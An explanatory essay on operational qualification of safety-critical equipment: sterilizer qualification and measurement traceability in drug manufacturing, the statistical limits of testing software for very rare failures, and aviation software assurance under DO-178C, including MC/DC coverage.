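# Operational qualification in safety-critical industries, and how measuring AI differs from qualifying aircraft and nuclear equipment

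## What operational qualification is and why regulated industries require it

Qualification means showing, with documented evidence, that a technology performs as required under its stated conditions of use before anyone relies on it. Aviation, nuclear power and drug manufacturing all require it, each under its own rules. People disagree about whether the practice can carry over to artificial intelligence. Some want to extend the existing regimes to frozen models, whose learned parameters do not change after approval. Others think AI first needs its own metrology, or science of measurement. A third group wants authorities to oversee the companies that build and use AI rather than certify the products.

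Operational qualification has a narrow meaning and a broad one. The narrow meaning comes from drug manufacturing, where the term refers to one stage in testing new equipment.

### A sterilizer before its first sale

Suppose a drug company buys a steam sterilizer, or autoclave, to treat sealed bottles of infusion fluid, the sugar or salt solution that hospitals drip into patients' veins. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the EU guideline on qualification in drug manufacturing, the company must show that its process gives consistent quality before it releases any product to the market, and the equipment in that process should already have passed qualification. The company first writes down what it needs from the machine and checks the design against that list, then tests the machine in three stages.

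Installation qualification establishes that the right machine has been installed in the right place and connected correctly. Staff compare pipework, valves and instruments with the approved drawings, check the materials of construction, collect the supplier's manuals and calibrate the instruments. For a steam sterilizer, Health Canada's *Guide to validation of terminal sterilization process of drugs (GUI-0074)* lists thermocouples, pressure sensors, timers and flow meters among the instruments that need calibration. The record consists of drawings that match the machine as built, calibration certificates, and draft procedures for running and cleaning the machine.

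Operational qualification establishes that the steriliser works across its whole operating range. Technicians spread calibrated temperature probes through the empty chamber, log them simultaneously, and find the zones that heat slowest and fastest. The temperature variation must stay within a limit set beforehand in the test protocol. An older text of USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the American pharmacopoeia, gives ±1 °C as typical for an empty chamber at 121 °C or above. The technicians calibrate the probes before and after the runs, because a probe that drifted partway through would make the readings unreliable. They record each probe's position, the readings, and any result that failed its criterion. Once the steriliser passes, the company can finalise its operating procedures and train its operators.

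Performance qualification uses real loads under normal working conditions. A chamber full of bottles heats differently from an empty one, so the technicians now put probes inside the bottles and look for the coldest bottle in the fullest and emptiest loading patterns. Health Canada expects consecutive successful runs that include the most challenging routine loads. The technicians also place spores of *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, a heat-resistant bacterium, as close as possible to the locations that are hardest to sterilize. The chance that a microorganism survives the process must be less than one in a million.

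Engineers calculate that figure from the D-value, the time needed to kill 90% of the organisms at a given temperature, rather than by culturing a million bottles. If N₀ spores go in, the expected number of survivors after t minutes is N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D). With a D-value of 1.5 minutes and a million spores, 18 minutes reduces the expected number by twelve powers of ten, to one in a million. The calculation assumes that the measured kill rate still holds when the expected number of survivors is far too small to count.

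A responsible person must formally release the equipment from each stage to the next. Under Annex 15, they may give conditional approval if a documented assessment shows that an unresolved problem will not affect the next stage. The company then validates the process as a whole, usually on at least three consecutive batches. It cannot rely on years of trouble-free production instead, because the European Commission no longer accepts retrospective validation.

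In the narrow sense, operational qualification is the middle stage, which provides documented verification that equipment, as installed, will "perform as intended throughout the anticipated operating ranges". In the broad sense, it means qualification for the actual conditions of use, in any industry. The broad sense includes much of what a drug company would call performance qualification, which often causes confusion.

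### Neighbouring terms

| Term | The question behind it | Example for the sterilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Does it perform as required under its stated conditions of use? | Temperature mapping, then runs with real loads |
| Verification | Does it meet its specification? | The chamber holds 121 °C within the specified band |
| Validation | Does the specified product do what its users need? | The specified cycle really sterilizes this fluid in this bottle |
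| Certification | Does an authority or accredited body formally accept that it meets stated requirements? | An inspection body certifies the chamber as a pressure vessel |
| Calibration | How far does an instrument's reading lie from a reference value? | Comparison of a probe with a reference thermometer |

Drug manufacturers use "qualification" and "validation" in their own way. In PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), guidance from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, "qualification" applies to facilities and equipment, and "validation" to processes, cleaning and test methods. Even this document uses "qualification" inconsistently. The glossary entry is about identifying attributes and setting limits on them, while the statement of aims is about documentary evidence of suitability for the intended use. The second meaning is the relevant one here.

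Certification is the easiest of the five to mistake for qualification. A drug company qualifies its own sterilizer, and inspectors examine the record. The regulator does not normally certify the sterilizer for its job. The pressure-vessel certificate in the table covers a real hazard, but it does not show whether spores survive in the bottom corner of the chamber.

### One thermometer

Every figure in these tests comes from an instrument, so qualification depends on metrology. For the probe in the coldest spot of the sterilizer, the measurand, or the quantity it is meant to measure, is the steam temperature at that spot during the holding period. "The temperature of the sterilizer" would be too vague, because temperature varies within the chamber and two honest technicians could report different values.

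Measurement traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference standard, each with a stated uncertainty. A technician compares the probe with the factory's reference thermometer. An outside laboratory has calibrated that thermometer against a better one, and the laboratory's own standard goes back to a national metrology institute. (Requirements traceability shares half the name and is a separate matter. It means documented links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it.)

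Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value should lie, at a given level of confidence. Suppose the three links in the chain carry uncertainties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 °C, all at 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(0.01² + 0.05² + 0.2²), or about 0.21 °C. Nearly all of it comes from the last comparison, on the factory floor. A company that must be confident the temperature is at least 121.0 °C therefore needs a reading of about 121.2 °C.

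Fractions of a degree matter because the rate at which heat kills microbes rises exponentially with temperature. Engineers commonly assume that the rate changes tenfold for every 10 °C. If a probe reads one degree high, the sterilizer's display looks normal, but the steam is at 120 °C and kills at 10^(−0.1), or 79%, of the intended rate. The 18-minute cycle from the earlier example then kills only as many microbes as about 14.3 minutes at the intended temperature. It reduces the microbial population by 9.5 powers of ten instead of the 12 the company believes it has achieved, which makes the chance of a survivor roughly three hundred times higher.

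### Why the evidence has to come first

Drug manufacturers adopted these routines after people died. In the early 1970s, patients at Devonport Hospital in England received contaminated dextrose solution made by Evans Medical. A committee of inquiry reported on five deaths in July 1972 and found that the fundamental cause was "human failings" at the firm, according to Hansard (1972), the record of the British Parliament. *The Lancet*'s account, *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution* (1973), attributes at least four deaths to acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to bacterial toxins. In the article's experiments, some bacteria from the bottles multiplied in dextrose solution to about ten million per millilitre within three weeks at room temperature.

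Infusion fluids also caused outbreaks of blood poisoning in the United States between 1970 and 1973. Pharmaceutical Technology (2018) links the outbreaks to inadequate container closures and sterilization at several manufacturers. In a history from ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineers' society, industry veteran James Agalloco traces pharmaceutical validation to sterilization failures of those years.

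The general argument for qualification is based on such failures being both severe and rare. Because they are rare, a manufacturer can run a poor process for a long time, see no harm, and conclude that the process is sound. Testing the finished goods does not help much either, since a sample of twenty bottles from a batch with one bad bottle in a thousand will contain no bad bottles 98 times out of 100. Schmidt, writing about the American recalls, concludes that finished-product testing could not settle whether such fluids were sterile. Because the failures are severe, manufacturers also cannot wait to see who falls ill, so they have to examine the machine and the process before the first sale.

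Buyers in regulated industries cannot check for themselves whether a product is safe. A nurse cannot test a sealed bottle for sterility without opening it and ruining it, and airline passengers and people who live near a reactor are no more able to check the equipment they depend on. Because customers cannot tell good products from bad, they cannot punish bad manufacturers by going elsewhere, as they do in most markets. A careful manufacturer therefore earns nothing extra for its care and may lose business to a cheaper rival. Documented evidence can replace the buyer's own inspection if a competent person has examined it and it exists when the buyer has to decide.

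The seller has access to the machine but also has reasons to interpret the results favourably. Delay costs the seller money, while a hidden defect mostly harms other people. A seller can misjudge the results without being dishonest. The Devonport committee thought that "too many people believe that sterilisation of fluids is easily achieved", a sincere mistake that also saved money. Regulators therefore insist that companies fix acceptance criteria before the tests, because a company that could choose them after seeing the data could pass almost anything. Under Annex 15, a company must record every missed criterion as a deviation and investigate it, and must scientifically justify any later change to the criteria.

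Liability is the obvious alternative to required qualification. A firm that expects to pay damages will take care in advance, but no one can sue until someone has been harmed. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak where victims cannot prove which product hurt them, or where the damage exceeds everything the company owns, as it easily could after a reactor accident. American drug regulation uses both approaches. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* on sterile drugs holds a manufacturer "fully liable for the shipment of any nonsterile unit", and federal rules also require validation of every sterilization process.

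These steps support requiring evidence before use, but they do not establish that a government must be the one to require it, since insurers or large buyers could in principle ask for the same documents. The historical support also comes from cases like Devonport, not from controlled comparisons. Devonport itself counts against relying on equipment tests alone, because the committee blamed carelessness and poor management along with the handling of the plant. PIC/S now expects a qualification study to cover operating procedures, maintenance and staff training as well as the machine.

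### What the regimes have in common

The argument for qualification is much weaker where failures are mild or easy to spot, and regulatory regimes require more where a failure would do more harm. PIC/S gives the example of an autoclave, which would likely need more qualification work than a machine that puts leaflets into boxes. Aviation and nuclear regulators sort functions into classes by how much harm their failure could do. For some functions, engineers must also meet a target failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour or per demand under stated conditions.

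The evidence applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the exact version of the hardware, software and settings. For a sterilizer, the loading pattern matters too, and the FDA expects batch records to document that each load followed a validated pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Validated State* (Mullan, Dayton and Stauffer, 2026) applies the same rule to computerised leak testers for drug packaging. Engineers may use the software to explore settings while they develop a test method, but they must lock every variable before validation begins.

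Operational qualification applies to a specific operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and has passed qualification. Testers concentrate on the edges of the domain, such as the largest and smallest loads, and infer that the system will also work under the conditions in between. PIC/S adds that a "worst case" should cover the boundaries of normal variation without pushing the process to the edge of failure. Inferring from the edges to the middle requires the system to behave smoothly between its extremes, as steam and steel mostly do.

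Independent review guards against sellers' optimism about their own products. In a drug company, the quality unit reviews first, approving protocols and changes, and government inspectors review later. For complex systems, reviewers in some industries examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Health Canada also wants independence in the hardware, with control instruments separate from monitoring instruments, so that a failed control doesn't also corrupt the record and make a bad cycle look good.

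Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes to a qualified product need new evidence or new approval. Swapping a part for an identical one may need only a documented justification, but Health Canada's *Phase 3, ongoing process verification* calls for a new microbial qualification after changes to equipment or process parameters. PIC/S also asks for periodic reviews because a series of minor changes can add up to a major one that nobody approved.

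Once a product is in use, reports from service provide a check on the original evidence. Under Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide*, a manufacturer records every sterilization run, investigates every failed cycle, and revalidates the worst-case heat loads at least once a year. Airlines and nuclear operators likewise report certain faults to their regulators, and a pattern of faults can reopen a question that the original tests seemed to settle.

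### Who does what

Several institutions share this work, and their roles are easy to confuse. The regulator sets the legal requirement, inspects, and can stop sales. A standards body publishes agreed methods. For example, the International Organization for Standardization has a standard for moist-heat sterilization that covers each of the three qualification stages, requalification and the assessment of changes (ISO, 2024). A test laboratory makes the measurements. An accreditation body examines whether that laboratory is competent to make them, but does not assess the sterilizer.

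The calibration chain ends at the national metrology institute, which maintains a country's measurement standards. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Britain's institute, the National Physical Laboratory, describes the job as providing traceability to the international system of units at stated levels of confidence. It sees a role for itself in testing AI systems, but thinks continuing conformity assessment of AI algorithms probably belongs with regulators or specialist organisations.

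All of these bodies leave responsibility with the manufacturer. A drug company may hire contractors for all its qualification work, but PIC/S still holds the company responsible for the standard of that work.

### The cost objection

Critics say that qualification is slow and expensive and protects established firms. The burden is real, and PIC/S calls it imperative that the most senior managers understand and commit the staff, time and money a programme needs. Companies seldom publish what they spend, so good cost figures are hard to find and critics have to argue largely from how the rules work.

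The complaint that qualification favors incumbents looks at least partly right. Three batches is the usual minimum for validating a process under Annex 15, but a company may justify a different number by citing similar products or processes already in use at the site. A newcomer has no such history, and it has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost of protocols, probes and specialists.

Defenders reply that qualification recovers some of its cost. GHTF's *Process Validation Guidance* (2004), from an international group on medical-device regulation, mentions less scrap, lower costs and a shorter time to market as possible benefits. The claim is tentative and the group has a stake in the practice, so it should not carry much weight. A better reply is that the rules are flexible. Companies need not repeat at the factory a test they ran at the supplier's site if they can show that transport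 and installation do not affect the result. In exceptional cases with a strong benefit to patients, they may begin routine production before validation is complete. Regulators do not seem to think they ask for too much. In January 2026, European inspectors and PIC/S proposed making Annex 15 mandatory for manufacturers of active substances, according to *The Annex 15 Revision Is Coming* (2026).

Most people who have read about Devonport would accept the burden of qualification for infusion fluids. A harder objection to answer is that qualification can discourage improvement. Every change to a qualified sterilizer needs an assessment and perhaps new runs, so a company may keep an old cycle that its own engineers know is inferior. Manufacturers tolerate this because sterilizers seldom change. A developer who releases a new version of a product every few weeks would have to repeat the assessment,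 and perhaps the runs, each time.

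## What testing can prove about rare failures

A drug company can put the chance of a surviving microbe below one in a million because heat kills spores at a steady rate, which engineers can measure and extrapolate. Software has no comparable law. It does not wear out, and a program that fails on an input will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Engineers can still give software a failure rate because they can't predict when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. The direct way to estimate that rate is to run the software and count the failures, which works for modest reliability targets but not for the ones airliners have to meet.

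### How long a clean run has to be

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with failure rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ hours.

Some software acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor, so testers count demands instead of hours. If each demand fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−pn), so the same rule holds as for hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for 95% confidence, where the multiplier is 3, and for 99%, where it is 4.6.

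| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| At most 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| At most 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

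A simulator that ran one demand a minute would complete 30,000 in three weeks. Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion hours would still take 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated that the system met this target. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

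*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test plan for a reactor protection system with the same target. The utility could simulate demands statistically like the real ones and tell whether the system had handled each one correctly. The plan required 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. The utility had volunteered for this testing, and the licensing decision itself was based on qualitative arguments.

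If the system fails during the test, engineers have to fix the fault, and someone has to decide how much more testing to require. Repeating the original test is less strict than it looks. It gives no credit for earlier successes, but even a bad system will eventually pass by luck if it can keep retaking the test. Littlewood and Wright instead count the failure as evidence. They would require 5,635 further demands without a failure if the system failed on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it failed on the last demand of the test. Their figures don't account for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

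### Why a billion hours is out of reach

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10/−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few to estimate the rate well.

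Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrinks to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer, however, handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. In their view, the doubt is then about the test equipment, particularly whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

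Reliability growth models can still require impractically long tests. Engineers using them test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth, and on the fitted line each fix cut it roughly fourfold. At ten inputs per second, the mission target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Even for a slow system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last necessary bug in A1 would take 42 years.

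These figures favor the method, because they assume the line stays straight across eleven or twelve powers of ten where nobody has any data. The sterilizer calculation also extrapolates, but spores die in much the same way from batch to batch. Programs vary far more. Across the six in the experiment, the fitted improvement per fix ranged from less than twofold to nearly fortyfold.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, even though each version fails often enough for testers to measure its rate. If the failures are not independent, the system's failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour.

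Hardware engineers can often justify assuming that units fail independently by giving each one its own power supply and casing. The assumption is harder to justify for separately written programs, because programmers share training and habits of thought and usually work from the same specification. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot show whether very reliable versions fail independently. If coincident failures occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably show none. An engineer might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

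Separate versions still have some value. Les Hatton analyzed the Knight and Leveson data and estimated the average improvement from a three-version vote at five to nine times. That is far less than the gain of about 330,000 times that independence would bring in the example above.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined growth models, testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that each ran into limits as the target became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but often still several orders of magnitude short of what real applications needed. They set no universal numerical limit, because testing a few lines of reactor-protection code is very different from testing an air traffic control network. Later writers who attributed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to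 the paper misread it.

### What earlier evidence is worth

The 3/λ rule treats the software as if the assessor knew nothing about it before testing. Usually the assessor knows something, such as how the developers designed the program or how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results.

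Suppose prior evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that a program has no faults, but doesn't indicate how often it would fail if it had any. If the program is faulty and fails with probability p per demand, it passes n tests with probability of about e^(−pn). After n tests without a failure, the risk on the next demand is therefore at most (0.1/0.9) × p × e^(−pn). To be cautious, the assessor uses the value of p that makes this risk largest. That value is 1/n, because a program with a much higher p would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower p would rarely fail. The risk is then about 0.04/n. An assessor who began by thinking every value of p equally likely would get about 1/n, so the prior evidence reduces the number of tests needed to reach a given risk by a factor of about 25.

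If each hour counts as one demand, demonstrating a risk of one in a billion would still take about 41 million hours without a failure, or some 4,700 years. An assessor who was 99% sure that the program was perfect would need about 420 years, but most of the reassurance would then come from that prior belief. A single failure would disprove it, and the assessor stated no beliefs about how reliable an imperfect program would be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that with beliefs this sparse, no number of successes after a failure can guarantee any level of reliability.

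Their paper also shows how much more testing is needed under cautious assumptions. With a prior that makes all failure probabilities equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure justify a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges, and assumes the worst case within them, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands.

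The case for using priors seems strongest where the design gives grounds for confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) agree in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to establish very low accident rates. They argue that knowledge of the car's design could substantially reduce the miles needed if it gives strong reason, before testing, to expect the car to be safe.

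Test results may also be correlated. A long run of successes might come from many similar, easy situations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independent tests can lead to extremely optimistic conclusions. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, favorable results eventually reduce confidence in the system.

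### "Proven in use"

Suppliers often offer years of trouble-free service in place of a test. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a safety function with a permitted rate of one failure in ten million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, and the 3/λ rule requires only 30 million. Ladkin and Littlewood still think such arguments generally fail, because the rule's conditions are not met.

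The past inputs must have the same distribution as the future ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it be "identical". Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. The service records contain no use of that mode, but in the new application an ordinary combination of inputs switches it on, and the safety function stops. An operating system is even harder to assess because it carries information forward. A single "input" is then everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and such a sequence rarely repeats.

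Qualification tests often concentrate on the edges of the operating domain, where faults tend to cluster. This is a good way to find bugs, but testers cannot use the results to calculate a failure rate for ordinary use unless they know how often each kind of case arises in it.

Someone also has to notice and record every failure, including failures that another fault hides. Ordinary customer logs are unlikely to meet that standard. After any change to the software or hardware, engineers have to restart the count unless they can justify keeping the old evidence.

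Even a careful developer can miss a condition that makes its software fail. In one assessment, the developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning and assured the assessors that its software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that these problems undermine the statistical approach for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. By the 3/λ rule, those hours would have supported a claim of fewer than one failure per 11,700 hours or so.

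Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples break the model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call it a textbook mistake for a test to omit some of the dates the software will run on. Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini are right about the mathematics, but engineers can sample leap days only if they think of them first. Both sides accept that the conditions are sometimes met. The conditions are plausible for a reactor protection system that resets after each demand and may go a year between demands. They are much less plausible for a large program that runs continuously and retains state from earlier operation.

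### Why regulators look at how developers work

A reviewer who reads the date-handling code could find the leap-year fault in an afternoon, even though four years of running would not reveal it. This is the main reason regulators of critical software ask for evidence about design and construction as well as test results. Reviews, requirements traceability and mathematical proof can expose faults that random inputs would almost never trigger. A proof can cover every possible input if its assumptions about the environment are correct. Aviation regulators accept compliance with the software standard DO-178C, which calls for more such evidence where a failure would do more harm.

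The objection is that none of this establishes a failure rate. DO-178C itself says that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the odds of success. They also think people misread process evidence. Careful work makes it more likely that a program has no faults, but it does not show how often a faulty program will fail.

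Daniels and Tudor answer that after nearly 30 years, with some 27,000 commercial jets in service, investigators had attributed no loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements under the standard. The record is impressive but narrow, because it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its specification called for, but the specification was unsafe. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge this and regard requirements as the weak point.

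Littlewood and Strigini reply that the appeal to 30 years of service is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one. To estimate the chance that the next new aircraft will achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, defenders of the argument would first have to show that most earlier systems achieved that rate and that following the standard was the reason. A service record also accumulates only after an aircraft starts carrying passengers, so it can't establish that aircraft's failure rate beforehand.

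Even a small doubt about a system's probability of failure can greatly increase the estimated risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows only that the type is new faces a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. The estimate falls quickly as the type completes safe flights, because one of the worse types would probably have an accident early on.

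Peter Bishop and colleagues have turned this into a deployment policy for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes the policy under the name "confidence bootstrapping". Operators introduce the vehicles in stages and expand deployment as the record of safe operation grows, which limits the harm while confidence is still low. The public still bears some risk during the early stages, and Littlewood and Strigini consider the decision to accept it a social and political one.

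## How aircraft systems and software are qualified

Aviation regulators decide what evidence to require for an airliner's software based on the harm a failure could do, because nobody can test the software for a billion hours.

A single flight-control function can illustrate how qualification works. Suppose a computer can tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft nears a stall. The computer reads the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from a vane on the side of the fuselage. Boeing put a function of this kind on the 737 MAX, and it contributed to two fatal crashes.

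### Sorting failures by severity

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function could go wrong, such as staying idle near a stall or pushing the nose down in normal flight, and work out how each would affect the aircraft, its passengers and its crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sorts these "failure conditions" into five classes. The table below lists the classes and probabilities from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), along with the assurance level that normally goes with each class and the number of objectives that DO-178C sets for software at that level.

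| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
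| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

From minor upward, each step in severity cuts the allowed probability a hundredfold. A major failure condition may occur about ten times in a million flight hours, while a catastrophic one should never occur in the service life of the aircraft type. For the stabilizer function, the right class depends heavily on how the pilots respond. If they notice an unwanted push and correct it within seconds, the flight continues with a busier crew, but otherwise the aircraft may hit the ground.

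### Where one in a billion comes from

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures combined. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the officials assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

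The number is therefore based on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. The FAA warns that the number is not an accident-rate goal, and that a manufacturer cannot rely on it alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Engineers calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Suppose the stabilizer runs away only if two independent monitors have failed, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target for catastrophic failures. If one monitor can fail silently and stay broken for 1,000 hours until a mechanic checks it, there is about a 1% chance near the end of that period that it has already failed. The probability of losing both then rises to 10⁻⁷ per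 hour, a hundred times too high. Since 2024, FAA rules have specifically required manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last.

The multiplication is again valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

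This method does not work for programming errors, so regulators accept evidence of careful development instead, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### From the aircraft to the software

The main guide to developing aircraft and their systems is ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International. A companion document, ARP4761, describes the safety analyses. The FAA recognizes these methods but does not require them. Engineers are still working out how to apply the current edition of ARP4754, and SAE's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds 42 pages of explanation.

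In outline, the manufacturer turns each hazard into safety requirements, chooses a design that can meet them, and assigns an assurance level to each piece of hardware and software. For the stabilizer function, one requirement might be that a single faulty vane must never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract. Engineers then have to check that the requirements are complete and correct, and that the finished system meets them. If the design changes, they need to recheck whether the hazard assessment still holds.

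The assurance level determines how strict the software development process must be. DO-178C's objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and configuration management. Someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but for only five of the 62 at level C.

### Tracing and testing three lines of code

Suppose the requirement is to push the nose down when the flaps are up, a pilot is flying manually, and the angle of attack exceeds a limit. A programmer might write:

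```
if flaps_up and manual_flight and angle > limit:
    move_stabilizer_nose_down()
```

Requirements traceability links these lines of code back to the software requirement, the system requirement above it and the original hazard, and forward to the tests. A reviewer can start from a requirement and look for missing code or tests, or start from the code and look for anything that no requirement calls for, such as a hidden mode that might surprise a pilot.

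Testers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests exercise, a measure called structural coverage. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

Level C requires statement coverage, meaning the tests must run every statement at least once. One test with all three conditions true is enough here. Level B adds decision coverage, so the whole `if` expression must come out both true and false. A second test with all three conditions false achieves that.

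Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `or` in place of the second `and`, but the computer would then push the nose down whenever a pilot flew manually with the flaps up, at any angle of attack.

Level A therefore requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests do this:

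| Test | Flaps up | Manual flight | Angle above limit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nose down |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No action |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No action |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No action |

Comparing test 1 with test 2 isolates the effect of the flaps, and comparing it with tests 3 and 4 does the same for the other two conditions. The mistaken `or` would fail tests 2, 3 and 4. Three conditions have only eight possible combinations, so MC/DC saves just four tests here, but with ten conditions it needs as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. But Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

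MC/DC can't reveal a bad requirement. The code above can pass all four tests and still push the nose down in level flight if a broken vane sends it the wrong angle. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a software vendor's guide to the previous edition, calls that edition "more of a correctness standard than a safety standard".

### Equipment and development tools

The computer and the vane must also withstand conditions on an aircraft. DO-160 describes laboratory tests for temperature, vibration, moisture, electrical disturbances, lightning and other conditions. These tests are aviation's closest equivalent to the sterilizer tests described earlier. The FAA expects conditions in service to be no harsher than those the equipment has been qualified for.

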